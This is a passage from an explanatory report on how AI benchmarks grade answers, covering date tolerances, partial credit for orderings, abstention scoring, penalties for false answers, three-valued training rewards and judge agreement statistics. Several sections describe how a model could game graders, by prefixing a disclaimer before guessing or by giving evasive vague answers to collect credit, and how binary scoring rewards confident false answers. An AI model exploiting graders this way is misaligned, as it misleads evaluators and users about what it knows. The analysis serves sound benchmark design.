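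The tolerance doesn't make up for careless reference answers. Yang and colleagues had language experts listen to the recordings and correct the reference times before the 3-second rule was applied. Without these corrections, a 3-second error in the reference could use up the whole allowance.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, study whether language models reason worse when their software splits dates into awkward pieces. Their benchmark, DateAugBench, has 6,500 questions, some of which involve adding days to a date or subtracting them. The day, month and year must all match, and the judge is instructed to mark partial answers incorrect.

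Bhatia and colleagues deal with ambiguity by listing several reference answers. One question is what date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The answer is 18 November 1997 if that means 5 April, and 17 December 1997 if it means 4 May. The judge accepts either date, but no date in between. This is more precise than a tolerance because it accepts only the answers that the ambiguity makes possible. A benchmark could do the same for ages by accepting both 61 and 62 when a table gives only a birth year. A tolerance of one year around 62 would also accept 63, which can't be right.

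Coarse dates are treated less consistently. The paper's main text classes answers that omit required information as "not attempted", while the judge's instructions class them as incorrect. A date such as "November 1997" gets no credit under either label, but the choice of label affects the benchmark's other score, accuracy on attempted questions, which only incorrect answers lower.

An exact grading rule also requires an exact reference answer. Another question asks for the date 60 days after 05/01/1225. The listed answers are March 6, which is correct if the starting date is January 5, and June 29, which is one day too early if the starting date is May 1. A model that correctly answered June 30 would be marked wrong. The faulty date for the charity race in LoCoMo-Plus caused the same kind of problem, and a tolerance of one day would have prevented both.

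The same strict instructions appear in a later benchmark that uses several calendars, presented in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026). Some of its 15,000 questions use dates in the Islamic calendar, converted by software. Islamic months traditionally begin when someone sights the new moon, so the same day can have different dates in different countries. An answer that differs from the software's by one day may therefore follow another country's calendar.

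### Partial credit for orderings

Some questions ask only which event came first. MuLA-Bench scores these separately from questions that ask for a time, and the results are very different for some models:

| Model | Time of event | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| Doubao seed 2.0 Lite | 8.1% | 48.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1.1% | 26.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can understand events without being able to say what time they happen. Part of the gap between ordering and timing scores may come from guessing, though. A guess at the order of two events is right half the time. In a 37-minute recording, the typical length in this benchmark, a guess at a time has about a 0.3% chance of falling within 3 seconds of the right moment.

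The question of partial credit comes up again when a model puts several events in order, because its answer can be mostly right. Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, gave models images of four Indian artifacts and asked them to order the artifacts from oldest to newest. An answer earned a point only if all four were in the right place. GPT-5.2 did best, with 37.2%, while random guessing would get 4.2%, since only one of the 24 possible orders is right.

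One way to give partial credit is to count the pairs that are in the right order. Four artifacts make six pairs. If the right order is A, B, C, D, the scores are:

| Order given | Exact match | Share of pairs in order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1.00 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 0.83 |
| D, A, B, C | 0 | 0.50 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0.00 |

Exact match gives the second answer the same score as the last, although the second only swaps one pair of neighbors and the last is fully reversed. Scoring the share of pairs in the correct order distinguishes them, but it also raises the average score for random guessing from 4.2% to 50%. A score of 60% could therefore sound respectable but be barely better than chance. Doubling the share of correct pairs and subtracting 1 fixes this, because guessing then averages 0, a perfect order scores 1 and a reversed order scores −1.

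Partial credit could help compare the models that scored below GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.0% on this task, GPT-5-mini 32.3% and GPT-4o 30.7%. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is nearly 5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to show which of the three is best. Pair counts would use more of the information in each answer. They would also help explain why Qwen2-VL-2B scored 1.3%, which is worse than guessing. Its answers might have been close to random, or many might not have been valid orderings.

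Pair counting ignores how far apart the events were. Suppose the four artifacts come from the prehistoric period, the Bronze Age, the early modern period and modern India. Swapping the middle two misorders objects more than 3,000 years apart, since the benchmark's Bronze Age ends in 1800 BCE and its early modern period begins in 1526 CE. Swapping the last two could be a mistake of only a few years, because the early modern period ends in 1857, when the modern period begins. Both answers have five of the six pairs in order and would get 0.83. A museum that wants to catch serious errors would need to weight each pair by the years between its objects, which requires the dates as well as the order.

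## Unanswerable questions and "I don't know"

Whether "I don't know" is the right response to a question depends on whether the source contains the answer. Suppose a conversation records that Priya joined a choir on 7 May 2023 but never mentions an audition. "I don't know" is the right response if the question is when she auditioned, but a failure to answer if the question is when she joined. Even then, it is less harmful than a false date such as "8 June", which someone might act on.

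Two labels are enough for the audition question, where declining is correct and naming a day is wrong. On the joining question, binary grading gives both "I don't know" and "8 June" a zero, as RECON does on its free-text questions.

### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The questions come from 20 datasets, which also contain answerable questions.

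Some of these questions are unanswerable only for certain models. The benchmark includes questions about current events whose answers changed between October and December 2024, after the tested models were trained. A model with web search could answer them, so benchmark designers have to decide what a model may consult before they can label a question unanswerable.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Across 20 models from 2025 or earlier, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about topics such as unsolved problems and future events to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size had almost no effect on average recall. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy, but its recall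 stayed flat or fell.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing much unnecessary abstention, though they doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem. These results suggest that models could decline to answer more often than they do.

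### Why unanswerable questions need answerable partners

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. On LoCoMo, such a model would score 100% on the 446 adversarial questions but 22% on all 1,986.

Pairing each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one exposes a model that says "I don't know" to everything. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with mathematics and science problems, pairing each original with a copy in which they deleted everything before the final question. To do well on both, a model must decline the copy and solve the original.

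The choice of score still matters. The table compares three invented models on a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The careful model declines half of the unanswerable questions. Of the answerable ones, it declines 5% and answers 76% correctly.

| Model | Average score | F1 for abstaining | Both questions in a pair right | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
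| Always refuses | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers, 80% right | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Here it ranks the model that always refuses first. The last two columns avoid this. One gives a point only when the model handles both questions in a pair correctly (assuming that success on one is independent of success on the other). The other subtracts the refusal rate on answerable questions from the refusal rate on unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without cause, but a model that always refused would get a perfect recall score.

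Researchers who test memory systems on LoCoMo often drop the adversarial questions. Every remaining question has an answer, so declining to answer never earns a point. Tuning on those questions will therefore favor systems that always guess.

### Responses that decline and then guess

LoCoMo-Plus uses two labels for adversarial questions on the grounds that a model either declines to answer or makes something up. But a response can do both, as in "There is no record of an audition, but it was probably a Tuesday."

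Published instructions differ on how to grade such responses. The AbstentionBench judge looks for an explicit expression of uncertainty, and for some kinds of question it accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer. It would probably count the Tuesday response as an abstention. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its judge to treat even a random guess as an attempt and to ignore "linguistic cues" in the answer. Under that rule, "probably a Tuesday" would be a wrong attempt, because there is no correct day.

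If a judge accepts any disclaimer as an abstention, a model could open every response with "I'm not sure there is a record of this" and then guess. The disclaimer would earn the point on unanswerable questions, and if the judge also accepts hedged answers, the model would get full marks on answerable questions whenever it guessed right. AbstentionBench partly guards against this because its judge would also count hedged answers to answerable questions as abstentions, which lowers precision.

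The AbstentionBench judge also receives a label for whether the model should have abstained, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. On a borderline response, the judge could rely on that label and give the expected verdict, which would make the model look better than it is. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample, but that figure doesn't show whether its mistakes favored the model.

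Some mixed responses say that the conversation contains no answer but give one anyway. Half a point would give them the same label as vague answers and incomplete lists. A judge could instead record separately whether the response said there was no answer and whether it asserted one. A benchmark could then reject every guess or allow those with some support. For example, if a choir holds all its auditions on Tuesdays, "probably a Tuesday" is a reasonable inference, and the response is honest about what the conversation contains.

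### SimpleQA's third label

When a question has an answer, a third label can distinguish not knowing it from getting it wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which each model answer is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. The dataset includes only questions for which two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong.

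A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, and "not attempted" if it gives less than the whole answer without contradicting it. Hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect. On another question, naming both of Barack Obama's daughters is correct even if the response expresses doubt.

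The "not attempted" label also covers true but vague answers. For a paper with 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" and "around 100k" both count as not attempted, while "100k" counts as incorrect. The share of "not attempted" responses can therefore be higher than the share of abstentions.

Later versions define the grades differently. *Cortex* (2026) groups answers that are "too vague to make a factual claim" with refusals, but groups incomplete answers with false ones. If the correct answer is "grilled salmon", the answer "seafood" makes a factual claim and is arguably incomplete, so it could count as incorrect under *Cortex*, but as not attempted under SimpleQA's definitions.

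The 2024 results show how much the third label can matter:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

Under binary grading, GPT-4o leads Claude by 9.3 percentage points. But its rate of false answers is also 24.7 percentage points higher. If the grading deducts more than $9.3/24.7 = 0.38$ points for each false answer and nothing for "not attempted", Claude leads.

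Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ not attempted, it equals

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

They warn that a model can always raise this score by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. Weaker models can gain from even less certain guesses. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has chance $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever $p > F/2$. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have helped it.

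### Why guessing wins under two labels

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that binary grading helps explain why models keep confidently stating falsehoods. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their proof that abstaining never maximizes the expected binary score assumes that abstaining always earns 0, some possible answer earns 1, and the list of possible answers is finite. A model may be unsure which answer is right, but its probabilities for them can't all be zero, so at least one answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none.

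The proof doesn't cover benchmarks with unanswerable questions, because declining to answer those questions can earn the point. Suppose a model assigns probability $u$ to a question having no answer and probability $p$ to its best guess being right. Its expected score is $u$ if it declines and $p$ if it guesses, so declining is better when $u > p$. On the full LoCoMo set, where 22% of questions are unanswerable, a model with no other information should decline unless its guess has more than a 22% chance of being right. Removing the unanswerable (adversarial) questions sets $u$ to zero, so the proof applies again.

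### Setting a price for false answers

Benchmark designers can reward abstention by giving it a score $t$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. A guess with chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when $p > t$.

The same incentive can take the form of a penalty. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1 - t$ leaves a correct answer at 1, moves abstention to 0 and moves a false answer to $-L$, where

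$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table shows the average points from guessing under this version, in which abstaining always earns 0.

| Credit for abstaining, $t$ | Equivalent penalty, $L$ | Guess when 60% sure | Guess when 80% sure | Guess when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

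The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3, as in the Nature version. RECON's penalty of 0.2 on single-choice questions corresponds to $t = 1/6$, so a model that is 20% sure should still answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. These exams tell students the scoring rule in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same by including the rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Without it, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on a penalty that the question didn't state.

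They also looked at ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, has judges rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a partly false answer.

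Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. But the tests were prominent, and developers quoted them when releasing models. Some benchmarks do credit abstention, such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which the correct choice is often that the answer can't be known. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, includes BBQ on its safety leaderboard but not on its main one.

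### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces false answers. In this method, a model answers the same question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers ran the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models in February 2026.

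Each cell below shows the score without the method, then the score with it. "Closed" means the question didn't mention the scoring rule.

| Model | Closed, $L=0$ | Closed, $L=1$ | Open, $L=0$ | Open, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
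| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (closed, $L=0$). The closed scores also show how many false answers it removed, because the score at $L=1$ is the share correct minus the share wrong. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but accuracy reflects only the drop in its correct answers from 49% to 42%.

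With an open rubric, the method raised every score, and Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. But two features of the experiment weaken the case for openness in particular. First, a closed rubric with a penalty of 1 already favored the method for all four models, so the penalty was enough without openness. Second, the researchers changed the open-rubric method at $L=0$, where abstaining was pointless, and had the model pick the better of its two responses instead. The gains of 1 or 2 points there came from a different procedure than the one that lost points under the closed rubric.

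The scores without the method are better evidence for openness. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude to make its best guess when errors carried no penalty raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. The models had been too cautious or not cautious enough for the scoring rule, which accounted for some of the gaps in the closed results.

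Two smaller OpenAI models show the same pattern. With no stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% falsely, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% falsely. When the models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's were 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by only about 6. Roughly one in ten of the answers it had withheld would therefore have been right, so most of its abstentions were well judged.

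Without the method, all four main models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering, so a model could follow stated penalties well and still misjudge how much a wrong answer to an ordinary question matters. Open and closed rubrics therefore measure different abilities. The researchers also call their three categories too simple, because they don't distinguish small errors from large ones or "I would guess" from a flat assertion.

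### Whether a model abstains on the right questions

A model can improve a score that penalizes errors by abstaining more, even if it gives up many correct answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, check for this by having the model give its best guess after each abstention. Their measure is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers that it withheld. Random abstention scores 0, and withholding every error but no correct answers scores 1.

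Their own method prompts the model to state its confidence, gives it some principles about honesty, and tells it that it will score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and +0.4 for abstaining. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure facts. The percentages are calculated from the published rates.

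| Instructions or method | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct minus false | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 45% | 52% | 3% | −6 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" allowed if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% | 16 | 0.35 |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 16 | 0.44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38% | 18% | 44% | 20 | 0.48 |

Permission to say "I don't know" and I-CALM have the same average score, counted as correct minus false answers. That average doesn't show that one withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, while the other withheld 19%.

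I-CALM's announced payoffs rank the methods differently than its targeting measure does. With each abstention counted as 0.4 points, plain permission would earn 0.45 points per question and I-CALM 0.34. Only about 65% of GPT-5 mini's answers under I-CALM were right, so it answered too often for a rule that called for 70% confidence in each answer. Zong and colleagues nevertheless found that the announced payoff for abstaining affected the models' behavior more than the method's other parts did. A simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, but averaged over three models, I-CALM's targeting was 28.7% better than that of the strongest alternative that answered the same share of questions.

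### When vague answers earn credit too

Many grading schemes that reward abstention also need a score for vague answers. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to Priya having joined the choir in May 2023 and probability $p$ to the day being the 7th. Naming the day earns $p$ on average, answering "May 2023" always earns $w$, and abstaining earns $t$. A model that maximizes its expected score picks the option that earns the most on average.

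| Vague answer, $w$ | Abstention, $t$ | Best choice if 40% sure of the day | If 60% sure | If 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Name the day | Name the day | Name the day |
| 0.5 | 0 | "May 2023" | Name the day | Name the day |
| 0 | 0.5 | Abstain | Name the day | Name the day |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | "May 2023" | "May 2023" | Name the day |

If $w$ is larger than $t$, abstaining is never the best choice when a safe vague answer is available, and one nearly always is. A model that knows nothing about Priya can say that she joined "at some point in her life". Evasive answers then earn credit meant for partial knowledge, and the benchmark no longer records when a model doesn't know. If $t$ is larger than $w$, abstaining scores higher than an empty answer, but it also scores higher than "May 2023", which could have told someone that Priya was a member by June.

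Vague answers can also be wrong. If the model is only 80% sure of the month, "May 2023" has an expected score of $0.8w$, where $w$ is the credit for a correct but vague answer. Under half credit that is 0.4, which is less than the model would get by abstaining if an abstention scores 0.5.

Heavier penalties for errors make safe vague answers more attractive. On the scale where abstaining earns 0 and errors cost $L$, let $v$ be the points for a vague answer. Naming the day beats it only when

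$$p > \frac{v + L}{1 + L}$$

With $v = 0.5$, the model needs to be more than 50% sure of the day to name it when errors carry no penalty, 75% when the penalty is 1 point, 87.5% when it is 3 and 95% when it is 9. With a penalty of 3 and no partial credit, the threshold is only 75%, so a model that is 85% sure of the day would name it. If "May 2023" earned half a point, the same model would answer "May 2023" instead. This caution may suit a medical question, but on a test of memory it means that the answers show less of what the model remembers.

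Ellinger and Groh's scoring formula distinguishes "May 2023" from "at some point in her life" because it gives no credit to an answer that rules nothing out. Changing $w$ can't distinguish them as long as both get the same credit.

### How CRAG and AA-Omniscience combine the labels

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that look up information before answering. It grades answers to 4,409 questions as perfect (1 point), acceptable (0.5), missing (0) or incorrect (−1). Adding 1 to each score and halving the result gives 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the values in the last row of the table above. A system that can safely give an acceptable answer should therefore risk trying for a perfect one only when it is more than 75% sure of getting it right.

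CRAG limits evasion by defining an acceptable answer as a useful one with, at most, minor errors that don't make it less useful. An evasive answer such as "At some point in her life" fails that test if judges apply it, but the definition also allows slightly wrong answers.

The missing label is broad as well, covering "I don't know", requests for clarification and empty responses caused by system errors. It also applies to the benchmark's 525 false-premise questions, such as one asking for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album. The right response is that she hasn't released one. "I don't know" earns 0, which makes sense because it leaves the user believing that the album exists.

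The table shows human-graded results for five commercial systems from 2024. The last two columns rescore the same labels with different weights. One counts acceptable answers as fully correct, as CRAG's automatic grading does, and the other gives them no credit, as AA-Omniscience does with partial answers.

| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Missing | Incorrect | CRAG score | Acceptable = 1 | Acceptable = 0 |
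|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 17.9 | 50.6 | 56.4 | 44.7 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 44.2 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.1 | 34.8 |
| Meta SG | 52.5 | 9.7 | 21.8 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 36.5 |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 39.3 | 30.5 |

ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG have nearly the same CRAG score, although ChatGPT Plus gave many more perfect answers and many more false ones. If acceptable answers earned nothing, Meta SG would lead. With two labels and no penalty for false answers, only perfect answers would count, and Meta SG would drop to last place, behind Perplexity.

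The penalty for wrong answers can also reverse a conclusion about whether a technique works. GPT-4 Turbo answering from memory got 33.5% of questions right and 13.5% wrong. With web pages and a database, it got 43.6% right and 30.1% wrong. Accuracy rose by 10 points, but the score with a penalty of 1 fell from 20.0 to 13.4. The added sources improve the score only if the penalty is less than about 0.6.

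AA-Omniscience scores partial answers and abstentions alike, so a model gains nothing by answering vaguely instead of abstaining. Because an error loses one point, the model should give a specific answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong. These instructions rank the outcomes but don't specify how much worse an error is, so they are only partly an open rubric.

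In the original results from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation that rarely matters in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of questions. The result follows from the penalty, because at $L = 1$ a model that is wrong more often than right scores lower than one that never answers.

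The hallucination rate, reported separately, is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a false answer instead of a partial one or none. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy, but its hallucination rate of 26% gives it a higher index, about −6. Someone who needs answers and can check them would prefer GPT-5, while someone who can't check them might prefer Haiku. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy.

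### Two and three rewards in training

The same choice arises when a judge's labels become rewards for training a model. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a binary reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and false answers, with a three-valued one that gives abstentions 0. It trains models with GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those whose rewards are above the group's average.

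Suppose one response to a question abstains and another is false. The binary reward gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the false answer −1, so training makes abstention more likely and the false answer less likely.

If a third response is correct and earns 1, the three-valued rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0, so training reinforces the correct answer and neither reinforces nor discourages the abstention. Under the binary reward, the abstention would be as far below average as the false answer. *TruthRL* reports that with three values, abstention became more common during training in groups where it was the best response available, and less common in groups that also contained a correct answer.

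AbstentionBench includes some evidence that rewarding only correctness in training can make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of the Tülu 3 models that the developers had released after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the final stage, which used automatically checkable rewards for mathematics and following instructions. The researchers suspect that the clear-cut reward was the cause, but they didn't test this by retraining the model with a reward for abstaining.

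## How reliably judges apply each scheme

A third label adds information only if judges apply it consistently. Researchers usually test this by having people and a judge model label the same answers and measuring how often they agree. Agreement is nearly always higher with binary grading, but part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate agreement.

### ResearchRubrics: less agreement with three labels

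*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria for grading the reports, all written by people. For example, a criterion might require a report on a medical treatment to mention side effects. A judge labels each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Each criterion also has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors.

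Nine annotators labeled 303 reports from three systems, and three judge models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labeled the same reports. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1. If a person gives label $k$ to $h_k$ criteria, a judge gives it to $j_k$, and they both give it to the same $m_k$ criteria, the F1 for that label is

$$F_1(k) = \frac{2m_k}{h_k + j_k}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power."

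There is little evidence on how well the grading schemes distinguish between systems, because the benchmark compared only three systems. The table shows their scores. The lenient scores are calculated from the strict and half-credit scores, since the half-credit score is always midway between the strict and lenient scores.

| System | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.5% | 67.7% | 73.9% |
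| OpenAI Deep Research | 59.7% | 66.4% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.7% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The systems rank in the same order at every weight for partial credit, so comparing them can't show which scheme ranks better. The gap between first and last is slightly wider under strict grading (12.8 points against 11.1), but a wider gap separates systems better only if the noise doesn't grow with it.

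Binary grading is also more lenient than three-level grading when a fault is partly present. Three-level grading deducts half the fault's weight, whereas binary grading counts the fault as "not satisfied" and deducts nothing.

### How merging labels raises agreement

Sharma and colleagues got their two-label results by counting every partial in the three-label results as not satisfied, rather than asking the judges to grade again. This automatically removes some disagreements. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a person and a judge might label the same 100 criteria.

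| Person's label | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Partial | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Not satisfied | 3 | 5 | 12 |

With three labels, the person and the judge agree on 63 criteria. On another 10, one chose partial and the other chose not satisfied. Merging those two labels makes these 10 count as agreements, which raises the total to 73 without any change in how either one graded the answers.

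Macro F1 rises even more, from 0.55 to 0.72. The F1 values for the three labels are 0.77 for satisfied, 0.29 for partial and 0.59 for not satisfied. Merging partial with not satisfied replaces their two values with 0.67 and leaves the value for satisfied unchanged. The invented judge therefore shows about the same increase as the real ones, even though its grading hasn't improved.

Two labels also make it easier to agree by luck. Suppose a judge assigns labels at random but uses each one as often as the person does. If label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the person's labels, both assign it to the same criterion for a share $p_k^2$ of criteria, and its F1 is $2p_k^2/(2p_k) = p_k$. Macro F1 is the average of these shares, which add up to 1, so a random judge scores about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

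Averaged over the nine combinations of judge and system, the real judges scored 0.73 with two labels and 0.55 with three. These scores are 0.23 and 0.21 above chance, or 46% and 32% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The judges therefore did worse with three labels, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

The wording of the labels may explain some of the remaining difference. The judge's instructions define partially satisfied as "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects" and say to use not satisfied when "key elements are missing." A report that leaves out an important element fits both definitions, so two careful judges could disagree about it. A clearer rule might prevent that without removing the partially satisfied label.

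### The same effect in real labels

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) has the counts needed to check this on real answers, which came from AI systems asked about companies' climate reports. A person labeled 330 answers correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the judges tested, then labeled the same answers.

| Person's label | Claude: correct | Claude: incomplete | Claude: incorrect |
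|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 |

The next table shows three measures of agreement calculated from these counts. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement is no better than luck and 1 means it is perfect.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68.8% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Two, partial counted as wrong (strict) | 78.2% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
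| Two, partial counted as correct (lenient) | 83.9% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

All three rows describe the same 330 pairs of labels. Macro F1 rises by 0.15 after a strict merge, but kappa rises by only 0.06.

The middle label was the least reliable. The person called 63 answers incomplete and Claude called 66 incomplete, but both gave that label to only 24 answers. Comparing only the totals would greatly overstate their agreement about partial answers. Because only one person labeled each answer, the counts don't show how often two people would have disagreed about the same label.

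Merging labels can also hide how much better one judge is than another. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, matched the person on 280 answers under lenient grading, slightly more than Claude's 277. With all three labels, Llama matched on only 179 and Claude on 227. Llama confused correct and incomplete answers 101 times and Claude did so 50 times, but lenient grading doesn't count these errors because it merges the two labels.

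### How far off the points are

Agreement figures count all mistakes equally, but when incomplete answers get half credit, some mistakes affect the score more than others. Marking a correct answer incomplete lowers its score by half a point, while marking it incorrect lowers it by a full point.

This leads to a simple relationship between the schemes. A mix-up between correct and partial causes an error only under strict grading, and a mix-up between partial and wrong causes one only under lenient grading. A mix-up between correct and wrong causes an error under both. If $E$ is the average error in points per answer, then for any set of three-level labels

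$$E_{\text{half}} = \frac{E_{\text{strict}} + E_{\text{lenient}}}{2}$$

For Claude's labels, the average error was 0.218 points under strict grading, 0.161 under lenient grading and 0.189 under half credit. Half credit had a smaller average error than strict grading, even though exact agreement was lowest with three labels. This relationship holds only when the judge assigns three labels and someone merges them later, because a judge with only two labels to choose from may decide differently.

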